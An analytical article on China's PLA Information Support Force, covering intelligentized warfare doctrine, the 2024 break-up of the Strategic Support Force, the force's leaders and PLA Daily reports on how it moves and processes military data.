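# The PLA Information Support Force and China's intelligentized warfare doctrine

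## From informatized to intelligentized warfare in Chinese doctrine

The Information Support Force is the arm of China's military that builds, runs and defends its shared networks and data services. When it was created in April 2024, Chinese strategists had already been writing for years about a shift from "informatized" warfare, in which networks link forces together, to "intelligentized" warfare, in which artificial intelligence (AI) handles part of the analysis and command. The force's work is relevant to this shift because such AI needs a supply of data.

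The People's Liberation Army (PLA) comprises all of China's military services and answers to the Chinese Communist Party. Its high command is the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. Under the CMC, the army, navy, air force and other services train and equip forces, while five regional joint headquarters, called theater commands, would direct those forces in a war. The Eastern Theater Command, for instance, leads the exercises around Taiwan. A theater commander therefore has ships, aircraft and ground troops from separate services, and can use them together only if they can exchange data.

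### Mechanization, informatization and intelligentization

Chinese texts describe military progress with three terms. Mechanization gives forces machines such as tanks, warships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) equips them with information technology and networks them so they can share data. Intelligentization (智能化) applies AI and autonomy to weapons, analysis and command. Official English translations use "informationized" and "intelligent" for the last two, so "intelligent warfare" in a Chinese white paper means intelligentized warfare.

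If a coastal radar picks up a group of ships, an informatized force displays the same radar picture aboard a destroyer, at an air base and in the theater headquarters, and officers in each place work out what it means. In an intelligentized force, software also compares the ships' movements with earlier ones, picks out the vessel that is probably coordinating the rest, and proposes striking it first. If the commander still makes the decision, the software counts as decision support.

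The quality of the proposal depends on the data the software receives. If the destroyer's data never reaches the headquarters, the software there will leave the destroyer out of its proposal. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) therefore identify integration as the key to the PLA's intelligentization goals.

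Chinese officers divide work between people and machines in a similar way. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, published in the military's official newspaper, PLA Daily (解放军报), 张 and 孟 (2026) describe AI as a tool for understanding the situation, analysing threats and drafting plans. In their account, machines do the quantitative work, while people make strategic judgments and weigh values.

### The doctrine from 2015 to 2022

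China's 2015 white paper on military strategy set the PLA the aim of winning "informationized local wars". "Local" means limited in area and purpose, as a war over Taiwan might be. The white paper already used the word "intelligent", but to describe weapons. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* quotes the white paper's list of "long-range precision, intelligent, stealthy and unmanned" equipment.

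Xi went further at the Party congress of October 2017, where he called for faster development of military intelligentization. According to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, he also advocated a joint operations capability "based on network information systems". The PLA uses the term network information system (网络信息体系) for the combined networks, data and command software that joint operations depend on. Xi thereby put both AI and the network that would supply its data into the Party's programme.

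The State Council Information Office's July 2019 white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, shifted the adjective "intelligent" from weapons to war itself. In the official English text, war is "evolving in form towards informationized warfare", while "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". This wording implies that informatized war had not fully arrived either.

According to the same white paper, the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization", is "in urgent need of improving its informationization" and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". Defense One (2019) contrasted the first admission with a 2017 statement in which Xi appeared to announce that mechanization was already complete. The white paper's target was to "generally achieve" mechanization by 2020. These admissions also support a case for more military funding, but the government had little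 reason to invent such basic shortcomings in a document meant for foreign readers.

The PLA's leaders chose to pursue all three stages of modernization at the same time. In October 2020 the Party announced a goal for 2027, which the US Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), translates as "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". Units that still lack modern vehicles or radios are therefore also supposed to prepare for AI.

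Two texts of 2020 brought these ideas into military teaching and regulation. *Science of Military Strategy 2020* is a work of military theory from the PLA's National Defense University. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) calls it a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration, probably claims too much, because a university's book can shape what officers think without binding what they do. The *Joint Operations Outline (Trial)* of November 2020 is binding. The Department of War reports that it gave the theater commands doctrinal guidance for the first time. The previous generation of doctrine dated from 1999.

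In his report to the 2022 Party congress, Xi told the military to "study and grasp the characteristics and patterns of informationized and intelligent warfare". The Department of War believes that in late 2022 the CMC began revising its military strategic guidelines, the highest-level orders for the PLA. It expects the revision to renew the focus on trends such as intelligentization without transforming PLA thinking.

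That is an inference, because the CMC does not publish the guidelines. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a study from the Berlin research institute SWP, points out that many key documents remain secret and that readers should treat Chinese military media primarily as a way of communicating with the Party leadership or on its behalf. White papers and newspaper articles are good evidence of what the leadership wants officers to believe, but much weaker evidence of what units can do.

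### Systems confrontation

The PLA is interested in networks because its theorists expect modern wars to be decided by a contest between whole systems of sensors, commanders and weapons, which they call systems confrontation. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Report*, a Ukrainian outlet's account of an American study, contrasts this with the older view of war as force against force or platform against platform. In systems confrontation, the attacker targets the connections within the opponent's system so that its forces stop working as a whole.

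An aircraft carrier, for example, is hard to sink. An opponent could instead blind the satellites that find targets for the carrier's aircraft, jam the link between the ship and its headquarters, and destroy the tankers that refuel the planes. These attacks would leave the carrier afloat but much less able to fight.

According to the Department of War, PLA-affiliated texts apply this reasoning to the start of a war, recommending cyber operations and other non-kinetic means against an opponent's command networks, weapon systems and support nodes. PLA thinking also extends the system beyond the armed forces to the civilian economy and its resources.

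If networks are the best target, as the theory holds, China's own networks are also the best target for the United States, and an attacker can break every new link that the PLA comes to depend on. In answer, 张 and 孟 imagine soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command centers that each observe and judge for themselves and share the results, so that the rest could carry on after an attack disabled a command post. Sharing those results would still require connections that survive the attack.

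### Multi-domain precision warfare

Multi-domain precision warfare is the PLA's concept for winning a confrontation of this kind. The Department of War calls it the "core operational concept" and places it between the strategic guidelines, which are too general to carry out directly, and joint doctrine, which regulates operations and training. Its four steps require AI to different degrees.

It begins with sensing. Satellites, long-range radars, aircraft and ships watch the opponent across domains (land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum). This depends mainly on sensors and communications, with AI in a supporting role. For example, the Department of War lists automatic detection and tracking from low-orbit satellites among the technologies the PLA is investing in.

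Headquarters then has to combine the reports into one picture. A satellite image, a radar echo and an intercepted radio signal may all come from the same ship, and headquarters has to recognize that they do. Staff officers with ordinary software can match a modest number of such reports but fall behind when thousands arrive at once, so this is the first step that calls for AI. 张 and 孟 argue that commanders used to have too little information and now have too much. They want algorithms that rate each report for reliability and freshness, discard the noise and keep the picture up to date.

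The search for weak points is the step that depends most on AI. The PLA would have to work out how the opponent's sensors, headquarters and weapons rely on one another, and which loss would do the most damage. 张 and 孟 suggest that algorithms could identify an opposing command's habits from large amounts of communications data. They also propose using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to estimate the likelihood of each of the opponent's possible moves. Errors at this step are serious because if the software misjudges which headquarters matters, the PLA will hit the wrong one, however accurate its weapons are.

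The joint strike comes last. Forces from several domains attack the chosen points together under a centralized command. AI can draft the plan and match weapons to targets, but carrying it out requires fast links between units that may never have worked together. *战场一张网 万物可“智联”* (李, 刘 and 贾, 2026) describes how Yin Hao, a communications specialist at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, envisages a network that opens temporary high-priority data channels between firing units from different formations.

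AI's role is better documented for the middle of this sequence than for the end. In the Department of War's summary of the concept, AI and big data are used to process information quickly so that commanders can decide quickly, which covers fusing the data and finding weak points. Chinese articles describe AI that drafts strike plans, but they are about intelligentized war in general.

Those articles also disagree about who should decide. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026) reports on an article in *China Military Science* by Major General Zhu, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, who wants algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. 张 and 孟 think the search for an optimal plan is a mistake because the best answer keeps changing during the battle. They would have software list the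 options with their odds and costs, and then choose one that is good enough. Mayer finds a third emphasis in *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, where AI speeds up decisions at the center and gives subordinates no new freedom. That fits the "centralized command" of multi-domain precision warfare better than it fits the self-directing units that 张 and 孟 describe.

The term "multi-domain precision warfare" is Chinese. Exovera's *The PLA’s Use of Multi-Domain Mesh Networks* (2025) gives the original as 多域精确作战, and the Department of War traces it to PLA writings that began in 2021. But the concept is known abroad mainly through the Pentagon's annual reports, which summarise those writings and quote a few phrases. C4ISRNET's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* (2023), an early press account, relied on the Pentagon's 2022 report and on US officials, who described the concept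 as a response to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's own project for linking its forces. They may be right, but people who run such a project are also likely to see similarities to it in a rival's plans. The broad outline is credible because Chinese articles describe similar steps in their own words, but the details are less certain.

### Chinese military writing in 2026

In April 2026 PLA Daily published a commentary on the use of AI in the American and Israeli campaign in Iran. According to Liu, in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, its main claim was that a military had for the first time used AI through the entire cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis to target identification, planning and assessment. The commentary called this a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare and urged the PLA to speed up its own integration of AI, mainly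 for situational awareness. In July, according to Сизов, Xi called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI. The war is evidence that other countries' forces can use AI in this way, but it doesn't show how much of the cycle the PLA can manage.

By autumn the newspaper had printed a more cautious view. 解放军报's *军规先于算法* (2026), from October, says that intelligentized war is only beginning to emerge and that a lead in technology does not automatically become combat power, citing muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons as examples that did not change war through technology alone. 解放军报's *聚焦“新基建”夯实作战支撑* (2026), from September, says that combat power comes increasingly from infrastructure as war becomes intelligentized. This comes closest to a rationale for the Information Support Force, which is responsible for networks.

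The doctrine's founding texts do not mention the Information Support Force because they predate its creation in 2024. The 2019 white paper describes the Strategic Support Force, which then included the information and communications units. The joint doctrine of 2020 and the original 2021 concept of multi-domain precision warfare also came too early to describe the new force's role. PLA leaders have complained that they cannot update doctrine as they go, but the PLA is still issuing dozens of texts under the joint doctrine, and these may assign the force its tasks.

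The PLA has started to update its official vocabulary. In November 2026, *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* (康 and 贾, 2026) reported that the PLA was distributing a new edition of its dictionary of military terms, the first since 2011. The new edition has a category for the Information Support Force and an entry for saturation attacks by swarms of unmanned craft. But an expert who worked on it said it met the needs of joint operations under future "informatized conditions", using the older term rather than "intelligentized".

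## How the Information Support Force was created and what it is responsible for

The Information Support Force was created on 19 April 2024, but its main units are older. They came to it through the Strategic Support Force, a larger organisation that lasted just over eight years.

### From one force to three

Xi set up the Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015 to bring together space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units from across the PLA. *China's Strategic Support Force*, by the American analysts Costello and McReynolds (2018), describes the method as "bricks, not clay", because the PLA moved and renamed whole organisations instead of building new ones. The paper bases this on tender documents and contracts, in which many units had new names but the same addresses and telephone numbers. These units formed two departments. One ran space launches and satellites, and the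 other handled cyber espionage, cyberattack, electronic warfare and psychological warfare.

The communications units joined the Strategic Support Force later, between 2017 and 2019, when the PLA transferred its Information Communication Base from the Joint Staff Department, which oversees joint operations for the CMC. Wuthnow (2025) writes in *A New Step in China's Military Reform* that the base managed the networks the services share, including fibre-optic cables. It also provided cyber defense and oversaw communications brigades in the theaters. In *Planned Obsolescence*, an April 2024 Jamestown Foundation article, Costello and McReynolds describe these units as a quasi "third branch" that stayed largely separate from the space and cyber forces.

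On 19 April 2024 the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force, and its three parts became the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force. The Information Support Force inherited only the communications part, so early reports that the old force had merely changed its name were wrong. Renaming better describes the other two, which Arthur (2024), in *China dissolves Strategic Support Force, focused on cyber and space*, thought were existing departments with new names. The Information Support Force was newly independent but made up of existing units, so the Takshashila Institution's Indian study *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025) is wrong to call it "a wholly new creation".

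### Four services and four arms

The PLA now has four services and four arms. The services are the army, the navy, the air force and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. The arms are the Joint Logistics Support Force and the three successors to the Strategic Support Force. They provide specialised support to the services and theater commands, and answer directly to the CMC.

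Wuthnow places the arms one level below the theater commands, whereas the Strategic Support Force had the same rank as them. He thinks this will make coordination easier because a theater commander no longer has to negotiate with a headquarters of equal rank. The Takshashila Institution describes the Aerospace and Cyberspace Forces as theater-level organizations, but offers no evidence for this.

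The Aerospace Force launches and controls satellites, tracks objects in orbit and probably operates anti-satellite weapons. The Cyberspace Force spies on foreign networks, attacks them and conducts electronic warfare. China's defence ministry says it guards the country's "cyber border" and doesn't mention the attacks, but the Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025) identifies a base within it that oversees China's offensive cyber units. The Information Support Force runs and protects the PLA's own networks, so it would have to keep American hackers out of the Eastern Theater Command's network.

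### What Xi has told the force to do

At the founding ceremony, Xi called the force a "key support for coordinating the construction and application of network information systems", which made it responsible for both building the PLA's shared networks and getting units to use them. According to the Takshashila Institution's paraphrase of the speech, he also told the force to support combat, fit into the joint operations system and pool information from military and civilian bodies. Much of the rest of the speech concerned loyalty to the Party.

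Xi visited the force's Beijing headquarters on 4 December 2024. He told its officers to combine different types of data and use them well, protect the networks and lead changes in how the PLA commands its troops. He also called the force "first and foremost, a combat force", so its engineers are supposed to regard themselves as soldiers.

These aims are broad, and the Takshashila Institution's account of the two occasions does not name a particular satellite system, frequency band or mapping service that the force is responsible for. In May 2025, the PLA opened a university for the force, formed mainly from two existing military schools. Its ten undergraduate majors include data links, electromagnetic spectrum engineering, information security and big data. These subjects suggest more specifically what the force does, since the PLA presumably wants graduates who can do its work, but the evidence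 is indirect.

### What analysts infer about its duties

Analysts infer the force's other responsibilities mainly from the units it inherited. On this basis, Costello and McReynolds say it is responsible for military networks and their long-distance backbone, cyber defense for military communications, and spectrum allocation, which means deciding who may transmit on which frequencies so that, for example, a destroyer's radar does not interfere with a nearby aircraft's radio. Wuthnow compares the force to the Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides communications for American commanders, with the defensive work of US Cyber Command added.

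*習近平時期調整組建「信息支援部隊」之著眼與影響* (陳, 吳 and 劉, 2025), a study in a Taiwanese military journal, presents the force as more aggressive. It associates the force with weapons for both attack and defence in cyber and electronic warfare, and warns that the force will threaten the defender's use of the electromagnetic spectrum. The force's origins fit the American reading better, because the Information Communication Base ran and defended networks, while the units that specialised in attack belonged to another department.

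It is less clear which force handles mapping, weather and navigation data. Wuthnow cites Costello and McReynolds as saying that the Information Support Force handles all three, but their *Planned Obsolescence* suggests that the surveying, mapping and navigation stations probably went to the Aerospace Force. The most likely explanation for the conflicting accounts is that the PLA has not finished moving the units. Burke's *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support and Assurance Mission* (2026) finds that most, but not all, of the groups that supply satellite information to troops had moved to the Information Support Force by February 2026.

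The main uncertainty is who controls Base 35, which oversees the PLA's weather, surveying and mapping brigades. Burke, who studies Chinese space forces for the US Air Force, expected to find it under the Information Support Force. She could not find clear unit designations to confirm this, and she thinks the Information Support Force and the Aerospace Force may continue to share the base. Both recruit meteorologists, but the Aerospace Force may need them only to forecast the weather at its launch sites.

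No one has confirmed that the force controls satellites, either. Costello and McReynolds expected it to manage the communications satellites, and Wuthnow treats this as possible. According to Burke, the Aerospace Force still tracks satellites and sends them commands, while the Information Support Force has probably taken over the communications links between satellites and the ground. For example, the Aerospace Force would launch and steer a weather satellite, and the Information Support Force would probably pass its images to the theater headquarters.

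### Wuthnow's three priorities

Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, identifies three priorities for the force from Chinese sources. The most basic is interoperability, the ability of equipment from different services to exchange data. A PLA senior colonel he quotes complains of incompatible hardware and software and poor information-sharing between units. PLA officers have little reason to exaggerate such problems in public. The complaint suggests that the Strategic Support Force had not fixed them, even though it had controlled the main communications units for at least five years.

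Another priority is to speed up decisions. The same colonel claims that commanders in past wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and only 15 percent considering operations, and that a networked command system would reverse the proportions. The Takshashila Institution attributes these figures to "empirical studies", but such an exact reversal looks more like a slogan than a measurement. The idea is still reasonable, because a commander whose staff no longer has to collect reports by hand has more time to decide what to do. Wuthnow infers that the force will also adapt command systems for AI decision support.

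The third is to defend the networks against attack, as the theory of systems confrontation requires. Wuthnow speculates that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Chinese leaders more aware of this need. According to a Chinese defence industry article he cites, Russia left Ukraine's civilian communications in place because its own troops depended on them. Poor communications also forced Russian generals to work close to the front, where Ukrainian forces could target them.

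### Why the Strategic Support Force was dissolved

The PLA has never explained why it broke up the Strategic Support Force. Wuthnow calls the force's creation the only military reform under Xi that the PLA has reversed, so knowing the reason would help in judging whether the new arrangement will last.

Costello and McReynolds argue that the Strategic Support Force was probably an incubator. In 2015 the PLA's space and cyber units were too scattered to stand alone, so the CMC put them in one force until they had grown. The force's staff department was supposed to direct operations, but it had the same grade as the two departments beneath it and so had limited control over them. The force also did not appear to create lower-level bases where space and cyber units would work together. The reorganization of 2017 to 2019 could have corrected these problems, but instead built up each branch separately.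 Costello and McReynolds think this suggests that the CMC intended to split the branches later.

Wuthnow objects that the PLA has never set up a major headquarters purely as a temporary measure, and that Xi's remarks in 2015 suggested he expected the Strategic Support Force to last. The Joint Logistics Support Force was set up in 2016 without an incubator. Costello and McReynolds themselves wrote in 2018 that the Strategic Support Force's structure was "first and foremost intended to create synergies" between different types of information warfare, which would be a reason to keep its branches together.

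They also think scandal may have hastened or even prompted the dissolution. Li Shangfu, whom Xi dismissed as defence minister in 2023, had earlier held a senior post in the force. Its last commander, Ju Qiansheng, disappeared from view that year amid rumours of corruption. In February 2023 the United States also shot down a Chinese spy balloon that had crossed its territory. Wuthnow replies that Li's offences came from a later job in weapons procurement, and that Ju reappeared without facing charges. The PLA also kept the Rocket Force, which had worse corruption problems.

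Wuthnow himself thinks the headquarters had become an unnecessary layer between the CMC and the space and cyber units, which went on doing the same work in the same places with little coordination from above. He accepts that the balloon may have mattered, because the force's leaders might have failed to pass on information about the program.

This explanation is the most convincing, partly because it also accounts for Costello and McReynolds's evidence. A failed merger would be expected to produce a weak staff department and a lack of joint bases, even if the CMC had not planned the failure. But the incubator theory cannot be ruled out without the CMC's records, and leaders who already doubted the headquarters could have used the scandals as a reason to act.

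### Weaknesses in the new arrangement

Removing the headquarters has left the CMC with more organisations to supervise directly, which Wuthnow calls a "span of control" problem. Xi is a part-time chairman who spends most of his time on politics, diplomacy and the economy, and in 2025 Wuthnow saw no one else on the CMC with a background in high technology. He expected the outcome to depend largely on the Joint Staff Department. He warned that unless the department managed the arms well, they could turn into smaller versions of the Strategic Support Force, with leaders who hide embarrassing information from their superiors.

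The CMC has since shrunk from seven members in 2023 to two in 2026, according to China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Corruption in the People’s Liberation Army*, after investigators turned to Vice Chairman Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. The Party leadership expelled both men in September 2026 for forming cliques and taking bribes, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). The department Wuthnow was counting on therefore lost its chief. Deputies and staff officers may be doing the routine work, but there are now fewer senior people to settle disputes between the arms and the theaters.

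Such disputes are likely in a war, because the theaters do not own the units they would need. The Eastern Theater commander, who would lead an attack on Taiwan, would have to borrow space, cyber, communications and logistics units from the CMC. If fighting also broke out on the border with India, the Western Theater commander would want some of the same units. Even without a second war, Wuthnow expects commanders away from the main front to lobby for a share, arguing that they have to deter one. Central ownership lets the CMC send scarce units wherever it needs them most, but gives each theater less chance to train with them in peacetime.

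Costello and McReynolds question more broadly whether removing a layer of command will help the PLA. They argue that it helps if the main problem is bureaucracy that keeps leaders from acting decisively, but could make matters worse if the main problem is that junior officers lack initiative, because the CMC could more easily bypass their superiors and direct them itself.

### The force's leaders

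Lieutenant General Bi Yi, a former deputy commander of the Strategic Support Force, became the Information Support Force's first commander in April 2024. He still appears to hold the post as of December 2026. He is not among the officers whose expulsion the Party confirmed that autumn, though this alone does not prove he remains in command.

The force has lost its first political commissar, General Li Wei. A commissar shares the leadership of a PLA unit with its commander and is responsible for Party loyalty, discipline and personnel. Li had held the same post in the Strategic Support Force, and he, not Bi, pledged the new force's loyalty at its founding. In February 2026 China's legislature removed him and eight other serving officers as delegates, according to Stratfor's *China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

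The Party's Central Committee confirmed Li's expulsion on 29 October 2026. There is little doubt that the Li Wei in the official communiqué is the same man. Although the name is common and the communiqué gives no posts, it lists him among the military cases, directly after Li Qiaoming, the army commander who lost his seat in the legislature on the same day. The communiqué accuses the whole group of serious violations of discipline and law but does not describe what Li did, so the detailed charges against Zhang and Liu cannot be assumed to apply to him. It names no successor.

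One visible consequence has been more political instruction. Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) describes a team of lecturers who toured the theater commands, services and arms in November to explain the plenum's decisions on Party discipline. Li's fall may also have cast suspicion on officers whose promotions he supported, because commissars have a large say in personnel decisions. There is no public evidence that his fall has changed the force's duties, its budget or how it runs its networks. In the month Li lost his seat, Burke found that the transfer of satellite support units was incomplete, but nothing connects the two.

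## How data, networks and computing reach Chinese units

Most of the equipment the Information Support Force runs is older than the force. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) dates the PLA's first experiment with automated command to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai set up a pilot project in the missile force. The PLA later built a National Defense Communications Network around underground fibre-optic cables, which an enemy cannot jam from a distance and must find before cutting. Satellites and short-wave radio supplement the cables and connect ships and aircraft, which cables cannot reach.

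The command systems that ran over these links were harder to get right. According to Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, the early systems worked individually, but the services could share little information through them. In the early 2000s the PLA pushed for common standards and developed the integrated command platform, a family of command systems designed for joint use from the start. It also introduced joint datalinks, which send target positions and similar data by radio in a fixed format. Kania thinks the PLA probably modelled these datalinks on American and NATO ones.

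She credits the resulting architecture with more resilience and redundancy than the Western approaches it drew on. That may be true of the cables and satellites, but in 2026 PLA units were still describing systems that could not exchange data, the problem the integrated command platform was built to solve.

The most detailed public evidence of how the networks perform comes from articles about the force's units that PLA Daily printed in 2026. These are official accounts, written to instruct other units and praise the ones they describe. In most of them, a failure embarrasses a unit, its engineers find the cause, and a grateful commander reports that everything now works. Reporters from the force's own newspaper co-wrote several of them. The articles rarely name the unit or date the exercise, so outsiders cannot check them. As with other official admissions, the failures are easier to believe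 than the fixes, although exaggerating a failure would also make the fix look more impressive.

### A special operations team asks for data

Data must be collected, transmitted, stored, processed and delivered before a unit can use it. A June PLA Daily report on one of the force's bases briefly describes a case that involves all five steps.

A special operations team practising the capture of a key position in dense forest knew too little about the weather and the enemy, and asked for help. The request travelled over the network to a command post, where staff from the base ran a data support desk. They sent up drones to look for the enemy, and the drones' findings also travelled over the network. The desk arranged access to weather data already held in another store, and specialists in the rear plotted the material on a map. A few minutes after the request, the desk delivered a data package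 to the team, which went on to complete its mission.

People did much of this work, with staff at the desk choosing the sources and the specialists doing the plotting. The article mentions no jamming or competing requests from other teams. If it is accurate, the chain can work within minutes when trained staff are waiting for a single request, which is easier than serving a whole theater in wartime.

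### Collection

Collection turns things in the physical world, such as a ship, a bridge or a storm, into records that software can read. Burke describes units that gather information from reconnaissance, ocean surveillance, early warning, weather and mapping satellites. Soldiers also collect data on the ground. PLA Daily reported on 12 August 2026 that, during that summer's floods in northeast China, a soldier from one of the force's units found a crack in a levee, photographed it with a handheld terminal and filled in an electronic form. The photographs, coordinates and water measurements then appeared on a screen at the command post. Survey teams used to carry heavy instruments from place to place and could cover only a few points.

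This step fails when a record is missing or out of date. The June report mentions a simulated battle that stopped because nobody had live data on the condition of a piece of equipment, and a unit that halted during a long move to replan its route because it had no data on the terrain ahead.

The base chose to build a general database for the whole PLA rather than collect data for each exercise as needed, although the work was slower and less visible. Its staff visited units, installed software and labelled records that followed different standards. The choice also matters for AI, because software trained on data from only one exercise is likely to do badly elsewhere.

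Users keep asking for details that nobody used to record. PLA Daily's 13 July report on another of the force's teams lists requests for the height of trees in a forest, corrected load limits for bridges and the weakest part of a building. Army aviation asked for the tree heights, presumably because helicopters have to fly over the trees or land among them.

### Transmission

A network should deliver data intact and while it is still useful. The 13 July report describes a joint exercise in which a drone collected valuable data but could not send it because the network was down. The operators had to wait for the drone to land, then copy its memory card to a computer. By the time the data reached the command post, it was too late to act on it. The team says its drones now send data during flight.

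A worse failure happened to a communications unit in the Karakoram, the mountains near China's border with India. According to PLA Daily's 5 October report, several of its stations had earned top marks when tested separately. When they had to work together in an exercise, one station lost a link and the next did not know, another had an equipment alarm, and a fourth was waiting for instructions. One link was down for more than 20 minutes before anyone noticed, and the directors ruled that the unit had lost.

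The stations had cables and equipment, but each monitored only its own section, and nobody monitored the whole route. Spare links are of little use without that monitoring, because staff will not switch to one until they know the first link has failed. Each type of equipment also had its own management system, and these systems did not connect to each other.

The unit responded by installing hardware that switches links automatically after a fault, and a platform that monitors all its equipment together. During a later night exercise, an important user's main link failed while the backup was also having problems. The rerouting was only partly automatic. An engineer at the control center ordered a new route around the fault, and the platform planned it and configured the circuits without the user noticing.

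The same unit helped the air force set up a link several thousand kilometers long for a remotely controlled mission. This would once have taken dozens of phone calls and several days of paperwork, and might still have failed. This time a higher center issued one order, each station along the route connected its own stretch, and the link was working in less than half a day. That is fast enough for a planned mission, but a commander who loses a link in battle would need the automatic switching.

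A control center that can monitor and reroute the whole network is also an obvious target. An opponent following the theory of systems confrontation would attack the center along with the main and backup links, but the outages described in these articles are much simpler.

PLA Daily's 2 August report describes another way to cope with attacks, used by a unit that the newspaper does not identify as part of the Information Support Force. In a simulated operation far from the coast, the main data center sent a naval formation packages of important combat data a few minutes before jamming cut the formation's satellite link, so its crews still had data to work with. The article does not explain how the center knew when to send the packages. It also reports that enemy positions kept updating in real time, which stored data alone could not have made possible. Either the ships' own sensors supplied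 the updates or the newspaper exaggerated.

### Storage

A storage system takes in records from many sources and should let any authorised user find them later. PLA Daily reported on 16 July that one unit, which it did not name, had a warehouse full of yellowing military maps, handwritten intelligence reports and old disks. The unit has been cleaning these records so that others can use them, then moving them to a cloud platform.

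The base in the June report is trying to build a larger system, a cloud service for the whole PLA. Its design is "physically distributed, logically integrated" (物理分布、逻辑一体), meaning that the servers are in different places but users can search them as if they were one store. Data can survive an attack on one site if other sites hold copies. The base also set common standards for data and for connections to users' terminals. The newspaper does not give the platform's size or completion date.

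Some units did not want to join. One delayed because it feared that changing its network connections would make its systems incompatible. The base's engineers spent three months standardising the connections and writing adapters before data could flow. Another unit's leader asked why the base was taking over his unit's resources. According to the newspaper, many units saw their storage equipment and data as their own property.

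The units had reason to be reluctant, because connecting their data meant giving up some control and risking a breakdown, while much of the benefit went to others. The base won them over by explaining the PLA's wider plans and solving problems for them, such as finding data that one unit lacked for a mission. It apparently could not order them to cooperate, perhaps partly because the force ranks below the theater commands.

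Security rules are another obstacle. The 2 August report describes units whose networks were physically separate, so staff copied data by hand or carried it between networks on discs. The engineers built a shared cloud and installed an isolation device at each connection point that lets data through in only one direction. This makes it harder for an intruder on one network to reach the other, but the PLA must design two-way exchanges separately.

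The common standards are still incomplete. The base had announced them almost six months before PLA Daily's 28 November report on another of the force's units. In that report, one of that unit's users was still asking for a unified data format, so that units could collect data once and share it everywhere.

### Processing

Processing turns raw records into information a commander can use, and the first step is to make the records consistent. In a joint exercise described in the 2 August report, a pilot received a target from a neighbouring unit and found that it had a different name in each unit's data system. Some systems gave figures to two decimal places and others only to the nearest whole number. An engineer exported the data from both systems and compared it line by line, but by the time he finished, the best moment to strike had passed.

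His team then registered every system under a standard name and wrote a converter that translates their messages into a common format. The converter runs in the cloud, so soldiers no longer need to carry special equipment to connect. This fix is practical, but every new or altered system may need another translation. Adopting a standard at the design stage would avoid that.

Consistent data can still be useless if there is too much of it. The unit in the November report had a huge store of data but little experience with its users, and answered requests by sending everything. Commanders could not pick out what mattered, and their decisions suffered. One engineer compared the data to cloth, when users wanted ready-made clothes. The unit now visits its users, removes the data they don't need and combines the rest.

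This improves the product but depends on engineers who understand each user's work. In the 13 July report, an engineer took more than ten calls in one morning, and his team regularly worked overtime. In a war, requests would multiply and the engineers might be harder to reach.

Software has taken over some of the analysis. The flood platform marked a leaking section of levee in red and put the probability of piping, in which seeping water hollows out the soil, at 87 percent. The commander sent a team, which dealt with the leak. PLA Daily does not explain how the software calculated the figure or how often such warnings are right. In another case, soldiers reviewing exercise data noticed that a patch of "lawn" had changed shape over several hours. They concluded that it was man-made, and their commander attacked the enemy there. The newspaper credits the soldiers with the discovery and does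 not mention AI.

### Delivery

The last step is delivering the finished product to the person who needs it. At the base in the June report, getting from collection to finished product used to take several days to several weeks. An officer proposed automating collection, processing data online and using AI to make the products. An experienced colleague objected that the old method was slow but safe, and asked who would take the blame if the new one went wrong. The base's leaders backed the officer and tried his approach in three detachments, partly by placing the most urgent data with front-line units in advance. PLA Daily reports that the cycle became much shorter but does not give the new time.

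It gives more detail about a warship, where an engineer from the base found that one system took several minutes to load new combat data because the data passed through too many points on the way. He and two soldiers tested ways of keeping copies closer to the user and cut the loading time by more than half, though it may still be slow against a fast missile. The PLA has since spread the technique to other units, where it has fixed nearly a hundred cases of slow systems.

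During one exercise, jamming paralysed an air force unit's command system. The unit asked the Information Support Force for help, but the paperwork took so long that the exercise had ended before the specialists arrived with their equipment. One of the force's units later built a work-order system, which PLA Daily described on 14 October. A soldier uses a terminal to submit the type of fault, its location and its urgency. The system then assigns a team and issues it an electronic pass for the site. Approval now takes minutes, and the user can follow the request's progress and rate the result.

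Repairs still take longer when a team has to travel. In one case, three soldiers drove several hundred kilometers overnight and repaired equipment just before an exercise began. The system also needs a working connection, which a unit with broken communications may not have. The force sends fewer teams out than before, and one of its officers says this is because users can now fix common faults themselves or with remote advice.

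The base in the June report closed requests promptly in its records, but users complained of slow handling and tedious procedures when staff telephoned them. The base now closes a work order only if the product suits the unit, helps it prepare for war, arrives on time and gets good feedback. Official figures for completed work, including those in PLA Daily, may likewise include requests that users thought were handled badly.

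### The vehicles at the 2025 parade

Fixed cables and data centers are of limited use to a headquarters that has to move. The force showed mobile equipment at the Beijing parade on 3 September 2025. Its formation was one of 45 in the parade, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA's New-Quality Forces*. China Daily's report on the parade (2025) lists four types of vehicle, for cloud computing, digital intelligence, air-ground networks and integrated information, and says only that together they can quickly set up new networks to support joint operations.

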